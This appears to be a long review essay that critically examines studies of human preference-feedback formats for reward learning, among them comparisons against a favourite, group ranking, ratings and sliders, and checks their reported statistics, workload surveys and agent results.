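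In their conference slides, Hwang and colleagues attribute a high cognitive load to separate pairs because a person has to remember 2N clips to state N preferences. However, 2N is the number of clips the person watches. They never have to remember more than two at a time, and can forget both after answering. Comparison against a favourite requires less viewing, but it is the only one of the three formats in which it helps to remember a clip for a long time.

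Participants also filled in the survey only after they had seen clips of the cheetah's progress under each format. If the cheetah ran better under one of them, people may have liked that session more because their work was getting results. Order matters too, since whichever format came last was freshest in memory.

Hwang and colleagues don't state how many people answered the survey, but the average ratings narrow it down. A mean of 3.93 is impossible with 35 whole-number ratings, because 137 points would give 3.91 and 138 would give 3.94. All three means are possible with 30 raters, or with 15. The ratings most likely come from the people who fine-tuned an agent. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, they would have given their 20 answers in one to two minutes, too soon for much boredom or fatigue, the main complaints about labelling. The people who gave 200 answers would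 have been better able to judge these effects, but there were only five.

The significance tests raise another doubt. Hwang and colleagues found all the differences significant in paired t-tests, with an average p-value of 0.035. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if people liked the formats equally well. An average of three p-values has no clear meaning, but it does limit what each one could be. If each was below the usual threshold of 0.05, none can have been much lower than 0.004. This is strangely high for the largest gap, the 1.73 points between separate pairs and comparison against a favourite. If 30 people's ratings varied by about a point within each format, a gap of that size would give a p-value below one in a million. So either some participants strongly preferred separate pairs, or the test included fewer than 30 people, or there is a mistake in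 the reporting. Running three tests also makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction divides the threshold by three, to 0.017, and at most one of the three p-values can be that low.

None of this makes it likely that people actually preferred separate pairs. The order of the three averages is plausible, and the gaps are large for a five-point scale. But the experiment is much better evidence that people had a preference than of how strong or widely shared it was.

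### Where the 29% comes from

Most of the evidence about trained agents comes from a simulated labeller. Hwang and colleagues built their formats into Meta-Reward-Net, an existing training method that uses separate pairs, and trained ten agents for every task and format. These are the average rewards on the five locomotion tasks, next to those of agents trained directly on the true reward:

| Task | Answers | Separate pairs | Against the previous one | Against a favourite | True reward |
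|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 400 | 862.5 | 883.7 | 907.5 | 957.3 |
| Cheetah run | 200 | 690.2 | 715.8 | 739.4 | 886.9 |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | 353.5 | 479.5 | 728.8 | 843.3 |
| Humanoid walk | 40,000 | 114.3 | 141.3 | 163.8 | 272.5 |
| Hopper hop | 4,000 | 26.2 | 37.3 | 100.1 | 273.5 |
| Sum | | 2,046.7 | 2,257.6 | 2,639.6 | 3,233.5 |

The overall gain of 29.0% comes from comparing the two sums, 2,639.6 and 2,046.7. The quadruped, a four-legged robot, accounts for 375 of the 593 extra points, or about 63%. Without the quadruped, the gain falls to 12.9%. The gains are 5% on the walker and 7% on the cheetah, where all formats work fairly well.

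Averaging the tasks' percentage gains equally gives a larger figure than adding up rewards. The average is 89%, because the hopper's reward nearly quadruples from a very low base, while the median is 43%. The gains vary too much between tasks for a single percentage to describe them. Comparison against a favourite helps a little on tasks where separate pairs already work well, and a great deal on some of the tasks where they work badly.

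The quadruped's results vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 274 for the favourite format. In the example clips on the project page, the agent trained on separate pairs fails to turn over and earns a reward of 112, compared with 934 for the agent trained with a favourite. The average over ten runs therefore probably depends heavily on how many agents learned to turn over.

Given the spread between runs, only the quadruped and hopper improvements are clearly larger than chance would produce. On the six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or hammering a nail, average success rose from 65.7% with separate pairs to 82.1% with a favourite. The advertised 25.0% gain is again relative, and the absolute rise is 16 percentage points. None of the six differences is convincing by itself, but the results from all 11 tasks are convincing together, because the favourite format had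 the highest average on every task. If it were no better than separate pairs, it would beat them on all 11 only once in 2,048 tries.

Comparison against the previous clip did much less well. It gained 10.3% in locomotion, but its success rate on the robot-arm tasks was 66.5%, barely above that of separate pairs, and it did worse than separate pairs on three of the six tasks. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this is because its derived labels depend on one another. They also describe the favourite format as more stable than the previous-clip format in locomotion, but by their own figures, results varied more between runs with a favourite on three of the five tasks.

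The advantage also depends on the amount of labelling. On the quadruped task, Hwang and colleagues repeated the training with limits of 100, 1,000, 2,500 and 4,000 answers. Agents trained with either of the formats that reuse clips earned higher rewards as the limit rose. With enough answers, agents trained with a favourite outperformed those trained on the true reward. This is possible because a learned reward can give an agent useful guidance at moments when the true reward provides little.

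These experiments leave out most of what makes labelling hard. The simulated labeller makes no mistakes, so no errors spread through the derived labels. It also answers 40,000 questions about a walking humanoid without getting tired or bored, whereas a person would need about 44 hours at four seconds per question.

### The same cheetah, with people and with a program

Cheetah run is the one task for which there are results from both people and the simulated labeller, with 200 answers in each case. They are far apart:

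| Gain over separate pairs | Simulated labeller | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Against the previous one | 3.7% | 38.6% |
| Against a favourite | 7.1% | 47.7% |

The simulated gain includes the effects of extra labels and of showing different pairs, but it can't include any change in how well the labeller answers. If training was otherwise the same, which the main text doesn't confirm, most of the 47.7% would have to come from people judging more accurately when one of the clips is familiar. This would be the best evidence so far that a format that is easier for people also improves the agent.

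Chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the 48% gap. In the simulated experiment, runs varied enough that two averages of five agents would typically differ by about 9% through chance alone. But people also differ in attention and in what they think good running looks like, and the main text gives no spread for these five participants. One participant who answered carelessly when comparing separate pairs could account for a good part of the gap.

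If the difference in accuracy is real, it has a plausible explanation. Early in training, two random clips often show cheetahs thrashing about on the spot, and the labeller can only guess which is better. A favourite shows a cheetah that has covered some distance. Participants reported that they mainly looked at distance, so with a favourite they can judge whether the cheetah in the new clip went further. A distance is also much easier to remember than a whole clip. The result may therefore be limited to tasks with one visible measure of success. To judge a backflip, the labeller has to weigh height, rotation and landing, so a remembered favourite doesn't provide a single measure to compare against.

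In the results from people, satisfaction and reward didn't rise in proportion, either. Satisfaction rose by 0.80 points from separate pairs to the previous-clip format and by another 0.93 from there to the favourite, but four-fifths of the gain in reward came with the first change. People trained a much better cheetah when one clip was carried over from the last question. Whether that clip was their favourite made little difference to the training, but more to how much they liked the work. Five people are too few to establish this, but the pattern is a reason to be wary of using satisfaction as a stand-in for the quality of the answers.

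Hwang and colleagues could test the accuracy explanation without new participants. The cheetah task has a true reward, so they could check for every answer whether the participant picked the segment that earned more. The main text doesn't report how often participants did so in any format.

### A design that would separate the causes

Comparing clips against a favourite instead of in separate pairs changes three things. The person already knows one of the clips, the gap between the clips tends to be wider because the favourite is already good, and the reward model gets more labels, about 35 instead of 20 after twenty answers in a row. Any of these might improve the agent, but only the first two can affect the person, who never sees the extra labels derived from their answers.

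An experiment could change them one at a time, with all clips drawn from a fixed collection:

| Condition | Clips on screen | Gap in true reward | Derived labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two new ones | Random | No |
| B | Two new ones | Matched to condition C | No |
| C | The favourite and a new one | Whatever arises | No |
| D | The same answers as in C | The same as in C | Yes |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of asking about wider gaps. B and C have equal gaps and differ only in familiarity. D needs no labelling, since the researchers would train another reward model on the answers from C plus the derived labels. If satisfaction rises between A and B but not between B and C, people like easy questions and don't care about favourites. A system could then offer them easy questions in the ordinary two-way format.

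Participants would complete the first three conditions in counterbalanced order. After each one, and before seeing any trained agent, they would answer separate questions on satisfaction, stress and workload. The software would record answer times and replays. Each session should involve hundreds of answers instead of twenty, so that people have time to get bored.

The number of agents matters as much as the number of people. If results vary as much as they did in the simulated cheetah runs, researchers would need about 60 agents per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% gain, but only a handful to detect a 48% gain. Because the clips are fixed, researchers could also train several agents on the same person's answers to find out how much of the variation comes from the people and how much from the training.

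### Placing a block with a real robot

Hwang and colleagues also tried the formats on a UR-5, a real robot arm that had to move from a random starting position to a target and place a block there. At every step it chose one of eight directions and moved a small, fixed distance. They trained the policy for 20,000 steps in a simulator, then reset the reward model and fine-tuned the policy for 3,000 steps on the real arm, using 800 answers per format.

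| | Separate pairs | Against the previous one | Against a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 34.4% | 41.0% | 50.5% |
| True reward | 17.1 | 20.1 | 25.9 |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 75.8% | 80.9% | 84.9% |

The formats ranked in the same order as in simulation, possibly because comparing against a favourite produced a more accurate reward model. From the same number of answers, that model predicted preferences correctly about 85% of the time, nine percentage points more than the model trained on separate pairs. The robot still failed about half of its attempts.

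The experiment adds little evidence about labellers. The main text doesn't make clear whether people or a program gave the 800 answers, and there are no workload or satisfaction scores. Hwang and colleagues also don't report the spread between runs, so it's hard to tell whether a difference of 16 points on one robot would appear again in another run.

### Since 2023

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with people or a detailed criticism of it. The closest work is by Choi and colleagues, who come from the same university department as most of Hwang's team. But they tested only the previous-clip format, not the favourite format that did best in every original experiment, and they didn't repeat the satisfaction survey.

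*ResponseRank* points out that both methods work only if the system controls which questions the labeller gets. A company that already owns a large collection of separate pairs can't convert it into comparisons against a favourite, because most clips in it appear only once. Testing the format on more people therefore requires new labelling sessions. Three years after the original experiment, the evidence for the format still consists of one survey item and the results from five people who trained a cheetah from scratch.

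## Experiments with group comparisons, ratings and sliders

In the cheetah experiment by Hwang and colleagues, people preferred one format and also trained better agents with it. Other researchers have tested formats further from the two-way choice, in which people judged whole groups of clips, rated one clip at a time, or moved a slider to show how much better one clip was. With groups and sliders, people gave more information in the same time or number of answers, but found them harder to use. Ratings are the only one of these formats that people found easier without clearly training worse agents.

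### Judging many clips at once

In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) showed labellers a map of still images from the agent's behaviour, with similar images close together. Labellers drew loops around clusters of images that looked about equally good, then ranked the clusters. The system treated every image in a higher cluster as better than every image in a lower one. Ranking four clusters of ten images each therefore gives 600 labels, because there are six pairs of clusters and each pair yields 100 image comparisons.

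Cluster ranking saved a lot of time on two of the three test tasks. When a robot arm had to reach a fixed point, cluster ranking needed 1,330 seconds of labelling to match the best result that two-way choices achieved in 3,345 seconds. When a simulated cheetah had to stand on its head, the times were 1,800 and 12,489 seconds. However, these figures come from simulated labellers. Zhang and colleagues timed real cluster rankings for a few rounds and assumed three seconds for each two-way choice. They ran the full method with real human answers on only two tasks, three times each, and reported no workload questionnaire.

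Kompatscher and colleagues cite Zhang's work when they say that group comparison greatly reduces workload. But Zhang's experiments measured only time, and a person can finish sooner despite thinking harder. Kompatscher's team found roughly this when they tested their own interface on people.

### From a group judgement to training pairs

Their interface replaces the map with the circular tree chart, in which every branch is a ready-made group. To build the chart, the software lines up the clips in time, so that the same movement at two different speeds counts as similar. It then repeatedly merges the most similar clips until they all belong to one tree. In ten test cases, clips on the same branch had more similar true rewards than clips in the same cluster on a map. This similarity matters because judging one group better than another makes little sense if each contains both good and bad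 clips.

Suppose the labeller prefers a group of five clips to a group of three. Zhang's method would record all 15 pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues tried this and found that the agent often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. They now draw only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, five in this case, and make sure each clip appears at least once. The labeller never judged any of these pairs separately, so they resemble derived labels.

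To suggest comparisons, the system looks for groups of similar size where its three reward models agree within each group but disagree about the difference between the groups. Using this interface, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do a double backflip with 1,032 preferences, which took 34 minutes. Christiano and colleagues had needed about 900 two-way choices and nearly an hour for a single backflip.

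### Ten experts with a hopping robot

For their user study, Kompatscher and colleagues recruited ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning. After half an hour of training, each participant used both the group interface and ordinary two-way choice, in counterbalanced order, to teach the one-legged robot to move to the right. With each interface, participants labelled for seven rounds of three minutes, and the system retrained the agent after every round.

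In those 21 minutes, participants gave 86.7% more preferences with groups than with two-way choice, and nine of the ten gave more. The error rate was also slightly lower with groups, where 10.8% of preferences contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for two-way choice. Groups therefore produced about 91% more correct labels. However, each pair that the system drew from a group counts as a preference, so one click on a group of five counts as five preferences.

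The agents trained with group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for those trained with two-way choices. They did better in seven of the ten sessions, and the four best agents were all trained with the group interface. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. If the two interfaces were equally good, the group interface would still produce the better agent in at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

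On five-point scales, participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but two-way choice as easier to use. Nine of the ten felt they had more control with groups. One participant called two-way choice "slightly boring and repetitive", while the person who trained the best agent found it quick and "less cognitively demanding". For these participants, the group interface seems to have been less boring but more mentally demanding. The published ratings don't cover stress, so it is unclear whether the group interface was more or less stressful.

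The labellers were also unusual because they work with reinforcement learning every day and know why an agent needs varied comparisons. Their training session was also long for such a short job. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the interface for concentrated, well-trained users and for fewer than 200 clips per round. One careless click can produce several wrong labels, as with derived labels.

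### Groups or the freedom to choose them

The group interface had participants judge groups instead of pairs, and it also let them decide what to compare, with an overview of all the clips and their earlier answers. Either change might explain the better agents. Participants' comments suggest that they valued the overview and the control at least as much as the groups. The experiment didn't include an interface that let them pick ordinary pairs from the same tree, which would have separated the two effects.

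A separate simulation comes closer to separating them. In one condition, the system chose the pairs. In another, it chose the groups, and in a third, the simulated labeller chose the groups. Each trained agent learned from 400 comparisons. These are the average final rewards over five runs:

| Task | Pairs, system chooses | Groups, system chooses | Groups, labeller chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
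| Cheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| Mountain car | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| Grid world | 762 | 712 | 770 |

Kompatscher and colleagues put all the tasks on a common scale and report that groups chosen by the labeller gave 69.34% higher returns than pairs. This is the main figure in their abstract, and it doesn't come from the ten experts. Groups chosen by the system gave 41.3% higher returns than pairs. Neither that gain nor the 28.04% difference between the two group conditions was significant. The difference is exactly 69.34 minus 41.3, which suggests that the percentages are distances on the common scale, not relative gains in reward. In the table, the hopper's reward rises by 68% and the walker's more than sixfold, while the mountain car and the grid world gain about 1%.

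Four hundred group comparisons also produced more than 400 labels, with an average of 690 when the labeller chose the groups and 1,209 when the system did. When the researchers repeated the simulation with the same number of labels in every condition, groups chosen by the system did significantly worse than pairs. Groups chosen by the labeller still did best, but their lead over pairs was no longer significant.

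The simulated labeller picked the groups by looking up their true rewards. It spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best, which a real person could do only after watching most of the clips. The simulation therefore shows how valuable a good choice of groups could be, but not how well people would choose. The ten experts found only about a third of their comparisons on their own, since they were instructed to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time.

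### Good or bad, one clip at a time

Rating puts less on the screen than group comparison or two-way choice. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared rating with two-way choice in a study of 20 people who had no prior knowledge of the simulated robots. Seven taught a cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a hopper to do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes on each format, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. In the rating format, they watched a clip of one or two seconds and marked it good or bad.

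To learn from ratings, the system rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest-scoring rated clip gets 0 and the highest gets 1. It then places boundaries between the rating classes to match the labeller's habits. If somebody has called 60 out of 100 clips bad, the boundary goes between the 60th and the 61st lowest scores. For a clip with score R, the predicted chance of a rating whose band runs from B₁ to B₂ is proportional to

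e^(−k(R − B₁)(R − B₂))

where k expresses how consistent the labeller is. The exponent is positive inside the band and negative outside it. With only two classes and a boundary at B, the formula simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(R − B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the boundary in place of a second clip. A labeller who marks a clip as good is in effect comparing it with an imaginary clip on the boundary. The labeller doesn't have to watch a second video, but has to keep the same boundary in mind for half an hour while the agent improves.

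After each format, participants answered four questions about how mentally demanding the task was, how successful they had been, how hard they had to work, and how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they were. The questions match four of the six NASA-TLX scales, leaving out physical demand and time pressure. At the end, participants compared the two formats directly and said which they liked more.

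Participants found two-way choice more demanding and difficult than ratings, and it left them feeling more insecure and discouraged. They also thought they had done the task better with ratings, yet they liked the two formats equally. White and colleagues consider the question about liking less informative than the others because liking is very subjective. One participant preferred two-way choice because it was more of a challenge. White and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but it fits the distinction between workload and satisfaction. The study reports medians and quartiles without significance tests, so it's hard to say how reliable any of these differences are.

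### More answers, similar agents

Participants averaged 14.03 ratings per minute and 8.7 two-way choices per minute, or about 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 seconds per choice. For the cheetah, a choice took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

How much information these extra answers provide depends on the mix of good and bad clips. If nine in ten clips are bad, which is likely early in training, a good-or-bad rating provides only 0.47 bits. Fourteen ratings per minute would then provide about 6.6 bits, compared with 8.7 from two-way choices between evenly matched clips. White and colleagues recognise that unbalanced ratings can hurt training.

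The extra answers didn't produce clearly better agents. On the cheetah task, the two formats did about equally well across the seven participants, and on the swimmer, ratings did as well or better. When one of the authors gave the answers, ratings did better on both tasks, but there was only one run per format and the author knew the method. For the backflip, the authors watched the best agent from each format and thought the one trained with ratings looked closer to a proper backflip. The paper doesn't mention blind judging, so they probably knew which agent was which.

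One of the cheetahs trained with ratings failed badly, perhaps because the participant misunderstood the task. White and colleagues therefore also compared the three most successful participants under each format, and ratings did better. This is a weak test, because if one format produces more varied results, its top three will look better even when its average is no higher. The comparison also leaves out the participants who struggled, and they matter most in a study of what labellers can cope with.

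The biggest limitation is the two-point scale. In a separate test, an author trained the cheetah three times with each scale from two to eight classes, and got better results with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The user study therefore used a scale that was less effective for training than it could have been, but that also required the least effort from people. Participants only had to choose between "good" and "bad", which takes less thought than choosing between "good" and "very good".

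### Better use of the same ratings

How the system uses people's answers matters a great deal. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) introduce a newer method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4). They object that the earlier method pulls clips with the same rating towards the same score. On a scale with several classes, the predicted probability of an "okay" rating is highest when a clip's score is in the middle of the "okay" band, so training discourages differences in score between okay clips.

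R4 uses only the order of the classes. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the reward model's scores, and computes a penalty equal to the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The penalty is zero when the model puts all the classes in the right order, however much the scores vary within a class. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, which would give the training algorithm no useful gradient, so R4 uses a smoothed version. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings, the reward functions R4 accepts are exactly those that put the classes in the right order.

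Eight people rated clips from fixed collections for one or both of two tasks, a reaching arm and a hopping robot. They could choose their own scale, extend it if they saw something worse than their worst clip so far, and skip clips when unsure. Their scales ended up with four to twelve classes. The researchers then trained agents with R4 and with the earlier method, using 100 ratings per person and task. Average reward was higher with R4 on both tasks (1,410 versus 724 for the hopper and −27.7 versus −44.6 for the arm), and both differences were significant.

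Both methods learned from the same ratings, so the labellers' effort was the same. The hopper's reward nearly doubled, a larger improvement than most comparisons between formats have found. This also complicates those comparisons. White's team found ratings and two-way choices about equally good on the cheetah, but they tested each format with only one learning method, and ratings might have done better than choices with R4.

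Participants in the R4 study also filled in a version of the NASA-TLX with scales from 1 to 7. The average workload was low, at 2.05. Mental demand and effort were both 2.29, and participants rated their own success at 4.86. The study had no two-way choice condition to compare these scores with, and people might well have rated that workload at about 2 as well. The researchers introduced the questionnaire after the first three participants had finished, which left only five people to answer it. The published averages fit seven questionnaires, so some participants probably answered once for each task.

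Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with two-way methods in simulation, using equal numbers of answers. R4 reached higher final rewards on four of six tasks, and a labeller would have had to watch only half as many clips. But the simulated ratings came from cut-offs in the true reward, whereas real participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards and spread their ratings unevenly over the classes. Encouragingly, R4 performed almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. It is still unclear how R4 would compare with two-way choice when people do the labelling.

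### Saying how much better

With a slider, people still compare two clips, but they can also show how strongly they prefer one. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) tested a slider with 21 positions, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One end means a strong preference for the first clip, the other end means a strong preference for the second, and the middle means no preference.

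The system assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the gap between the clips' rewards, until the gap is large enough that the person pushes the slider to the end. If someone does this for any gap of 5 or more, a gap of 2 would put the slider at 0.4. The slider therefore shows the size of the gap, while a two-way choice would show only which clip has the higher reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height, each two-way choice rules out at best about half of the possible weights. An exact slider position would leave only the weights that produce that gap.

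People don't place sliders exactly. From a pilot with three participants, Wilde and colleagues estimated a typical error of 0.35, or three to four steps on a slider with 21 positions. The steps are therefore finer than people's judgement.

In two user studies, held online because of the pandemic, participants taught a robot to serve a drink the way they liked it. They considered the choice of drink, the speed and height of the movement, and the position of a pan in the way. They answered questions either with a slider or with a two-way choice that included an "about equal" button. In the first study, 18 people answered randomly chosen questions in both formats. They also answered a set of slider questions that the system had selected for information gain, which means the answers should be informative and easy to give. In the second study, 14 other people used both formats, and the system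 selected all the training questions in this way. Each set had ten questions.

| | Study 1, choice | Study 1, slider | Study 2, choice | Study 2, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–5) | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Expressiveness (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| "The robot's behaviour fits my preferences" (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Prediction of new answers (closer to 0 is better) | −51.2 | −36.2 | −46.0 | −28.8 |

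The figures for the first study compare the formats on random questions. In both studies, participants found two-way choice easier, with p-values below 0.01. More surprisingly, they didn't find the slider more expressive, although it is meant to let people express more. They gave these ratings once, at the end. By then they had answered two or three times as many slider questions as two-way choices, because the held-out test questions also used the slider. Fatigue may therefore explain some of the difference in ease, though practice could equally have made the slider seem easier than it would to a beginner.

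### Better predictions, but not clearly better behaviour

The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability that the learned model gave to ten new answers from the same person. Sliders scored significantly better in both studies. In the first, the gap was 15 points over ten answers, so the model trained on slider answers gave each new answer about 4.5 times as much probability on average. In the second, it gave about 5.6 times as much.

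These ratios make the results look better than the underlying scores do. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model that gave all 21 positions the same probability would score −30.4. The slider model scored slightly better than this in the second study and worse in the first, and the models trained on choices did much worse in both. The models may still have predicted well which clip a person would prefer, but they predicted poorly where the slider would stop, and a model can learn that more easily from slider answers.

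Wilde and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the first study's analysis with a test set of three slider answers and three two-way choices, and the slider models still did significantly better. But half of this set was slider answers, and they don't report how well the models predicted the two-way choices alone.

The robot's behaviour is a more direct test. After each set of questions, participants watched the robot serve a drink in the way the system predicted they would like best, and rated how well this fitted their preferences. Two-way choice did slightly better in the first study and sliders slightly better in the second, but neither difference was significant. Selecting better slider questions helped more than changing the format. It raised the rating in the first study from 3.6 to 4.2, a borderline significant difference.

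Wilde and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy. The robot had only 120 movements to choose from, and ten questions may have been enough to find a good one in either format. Their driving simulation fits this explanation. After 20 selected questions, the learned behaviour achieved about 97% of the best possible reward with two-way choice and 100% with sliders, although the sliders had recovered the underlying preferences much more accurately. A robot can avoid bad options without an exact measure of how bad they are. The finer information from sliders might help in a harder task, but Wilde and colleagues did not test one with people.

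*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the slider's inventors, treats the slider as one of several comparison formats, along with rankings and choosing the best of several options. Its chapter on sliders uses the same driving simulations and drink-serving robot, so it isn't an independent test. The thesis also describes a way to combine formats. Three people walking in a motorised exoskeleton compared each gait with the previous one and also put it in a rating category. The comparisons capture small differences between gaits, and the system uses the ratings to learn which kinds of gait to avoid altogether. White and colleagues propose a similar combination, with quick ratings early in training and two-way choices later, when most clips are good and the differences between them are small.

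## User studies of ranking against two-way choice

Most direct comparisons of ranking with two-way choice come from outside reinforcement learning, in research on survey methods and on decision support, software that helps people make choices such as which job or college to pick. In work on training agents, a program often gives the answers instead of people. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), for instance, tests rankings of three to five images against pairs, but a vision-language model, a program that interprets pictures and text, judges the images.

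The human studies mostly use short texts, which people can scan in a second or two and keep in view, whereas clips take time to play. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared clips of a robot pressing a button or opening a door, two at a time, with separate play, pause and stop controls for each video. Someone ranking ten such clips would have to remember most of them or keep replaying them, so answer times for texts are a poor guide to answer times for clips. People's reactions to the formats, such as whether they like having an overview or struggle to order the middle items, are more likely to apply to clips too.

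### Choosing a job in one minute

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, collected 50 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants judged job offers that differed in salary, length of probation and days per week of working from home. They followed a written description of an imaginary person's priorities, so the researchers knew how much each offer was worth to that person. A labeller told to reward fast running likewise applies criteria set by someone else.

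Participants spent one minute on each of three formats, in random order. Each format started with two poor offers, and each question added a new one that the program predicted would improve on the best so far. In the two-way format, participants compared the new offer with the winner of the previous question, which stayed on the screen, so the study doesn't show how ranking compares with choosing between separate pairs. In the ranking format, they placed the new offer in an ordered list of all earlier offers, and could rearrange the list if they changed their minds. In the clustering format, they picked a single best offer and sorted the rest into good and bad.

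People answered about 15 two-way questions in the minute, but 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. Asked afterwards whether the effort per question was okay or too much, most said it was okay in every format, though slightly more said it was too much for ranking. But when they ordered the formats by how much they would want to use them for making decisions, they put ranking first most often and last least often. Clustering was the least popular, although the researchers had expected it to be the easiest and best liked. Participants most often felt that the program understood their preferences when they used two-way choice.

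Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that people liked ranking because it gave them more control and let them compare each offer with earlier ones on the screen. Kompatscher's experts praised the group interface for similar reasons. But clustering also kept earlier offers in view and let people move them, and it came last, so control and an overview can't be the whole explanation. People may also like to end up with a clear order, or dislike having to set a boundary between "good" and "bad".

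One minute is too short to show whether people would still like ranking after an hour. Participants had no time to get bored with two-way choice, and the list never grew much beyond eleven offers. They also spent part of the minute learning how the screen worked, which probably took longer in the less familiar formats. The effort question had only two possible answers, so it could miss a real difference in effort if neither format felt like "too much".

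### Ordered pairs per minute

Each ranking answer in this study placed one new offer in an existing list. The first answer ordered one pair, the second added two, and the tenth added ten, so eight answers give 36 ordered pairs and ten give 55.

| Format | Answers per minute | Offers seen | Ordered pairs per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | 15 | 16 | 15 stated, about 25 with derived labels |
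| Ranking | 8–10 | 9–11 | 36–55 |
| Clustering | 8–10 | 9–11 | 24–35 |

The figure of 25 assumes that offers arrive in random order, and the clustering figures assume an even split between good and bad. Ranking gave two to four times as many pairs per minute as two-way choice, even though each ranking took 6 to 7.5 seconds and each two-way choice took 4.

Ranking also provides more information by the stricter measure. A full order of 9 to 11 offers carries 18 to 25 bits. Fifteen comparisons against a favourite carry about 8.5 bits if the offers come in random order, and 15 separate pairs would carry at most 15 bits, even if every pair were evenly matched.

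Ranking could lose this lead when people are comparing clips. Suppose a labeller can't remember the earlier clips and has to place each new one by comparing it with old ones, as in the method by Choi and colleagues. Ranking ten clips then takes about 22 comparisons. At four seconds each, that is 88 seconds for 45 pairs, or about 31 pairs per minute. But this yields only 15 bits per minute, which separate two-way choices could also provide. Ranking clips gives more information per minute only to the extent that people remember what they have watched.

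The extra pairs didn't help participants find better jobs. All three formats led to offers of similar value after the same number of answers, and participants gave more answers per minute with two-way choice. In earlier simulations, where programs gave the answers, two-way choice did worse than all the other formats, especially when the answers were noisy. Ranking generally did best, but its lead over clustering wasn't significant when the answers were very noisy. The simulated task had five attributes instead of three, so the human task may have been too easy to show a difference. Finding one good job also requires less knowledge than training an agent, because a reward model has to score mediocre behaviour as well.

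### Two traffic experts in Amsterdam

Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the software on a real decision. Two experts from the city of Amsterdam used it to choose among 75 settings for traffic control in one of the city's busiest areas. The settings differed on 11 measures of delays and queues. Each expert worked without a time limit and stopped when satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
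| First format | Two-way choice | Ranking |
| Two-way choice | 22 answers in 4:06 | 20 answers in 2:37 |
| Ranking | 8 answers in 1:43 | 12 answers in 6:14 |
| Preferred format | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts were slower with the format they used first. Expert 2, who began with ranking, took about 31 seconds per ranking answer, while Expert 1 took 13 after practising on two-way choices. Testing only one order could have made either format look much faster, depending on which came first.

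Both participants preferred ranking because it made the settings easier to compare. They also chose the same setting as each other with ranking, but different ones with two-way choice. This could mean that seeing an overview helps people avoid settling too early, but two people are too few to tell. Their preference is still useful evidence because they were making a decision they cared about and the one-minute limit no longer applied.

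### Sorting colleges into lists, categories and pairs

*Evaluating Preference Collection Methods for Interactive Ranking Analytics* (Kuhlman, Schoenhagen and colleagues, 2019) compared three interfaces for ranking American colleges. Kuhlman's dissertation, *Ranking for Decision Making* (2020), describes the experiment in full. Each of the 144 crowdworkers used only one interface, dragging colleges of their choice into an ordered list, into high, medium and low categories, or into pairs with the preferred college on the left. A program then learned how much weight to give features such as cost and size, and ranked all the colleges. Participants could revise their answers as often as they liked.

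Categories turn into pairs in the same way as the clusters in Zhang's study, with no comparisons between items in the same category. In an example from *Fair Ranking System* (Schoenhagen, 2019), a student report on the same software, two high items, two medium and one low yield eight preferences. A list of the same five items would yield ten, and a labeler using the pairs interface would have to make eight separate entries to match the categories.

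These are the averages that Kuhlman reports, with the rate per minute worked out from them:

| | Categories | List | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| Colleges added | 69.9 | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| Colleges removed again | 13.4 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Minutes spent entering preferences | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Ordered pairs obtained | 2,185 | 401 | 4.5 |
| Ordered pairs per minute | 560 | 125 | 1.3 |

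The differences in time were too small to separate from chance, but people in the categories group added far more colleges. They made about 83 moves, compared with 16 for pairs, so each move was evidently quick. Kuhlman concludes that categories offer the best balance, with a lot of data for little effort. However, the experiment had no workload questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether the session as a whole felt easier.

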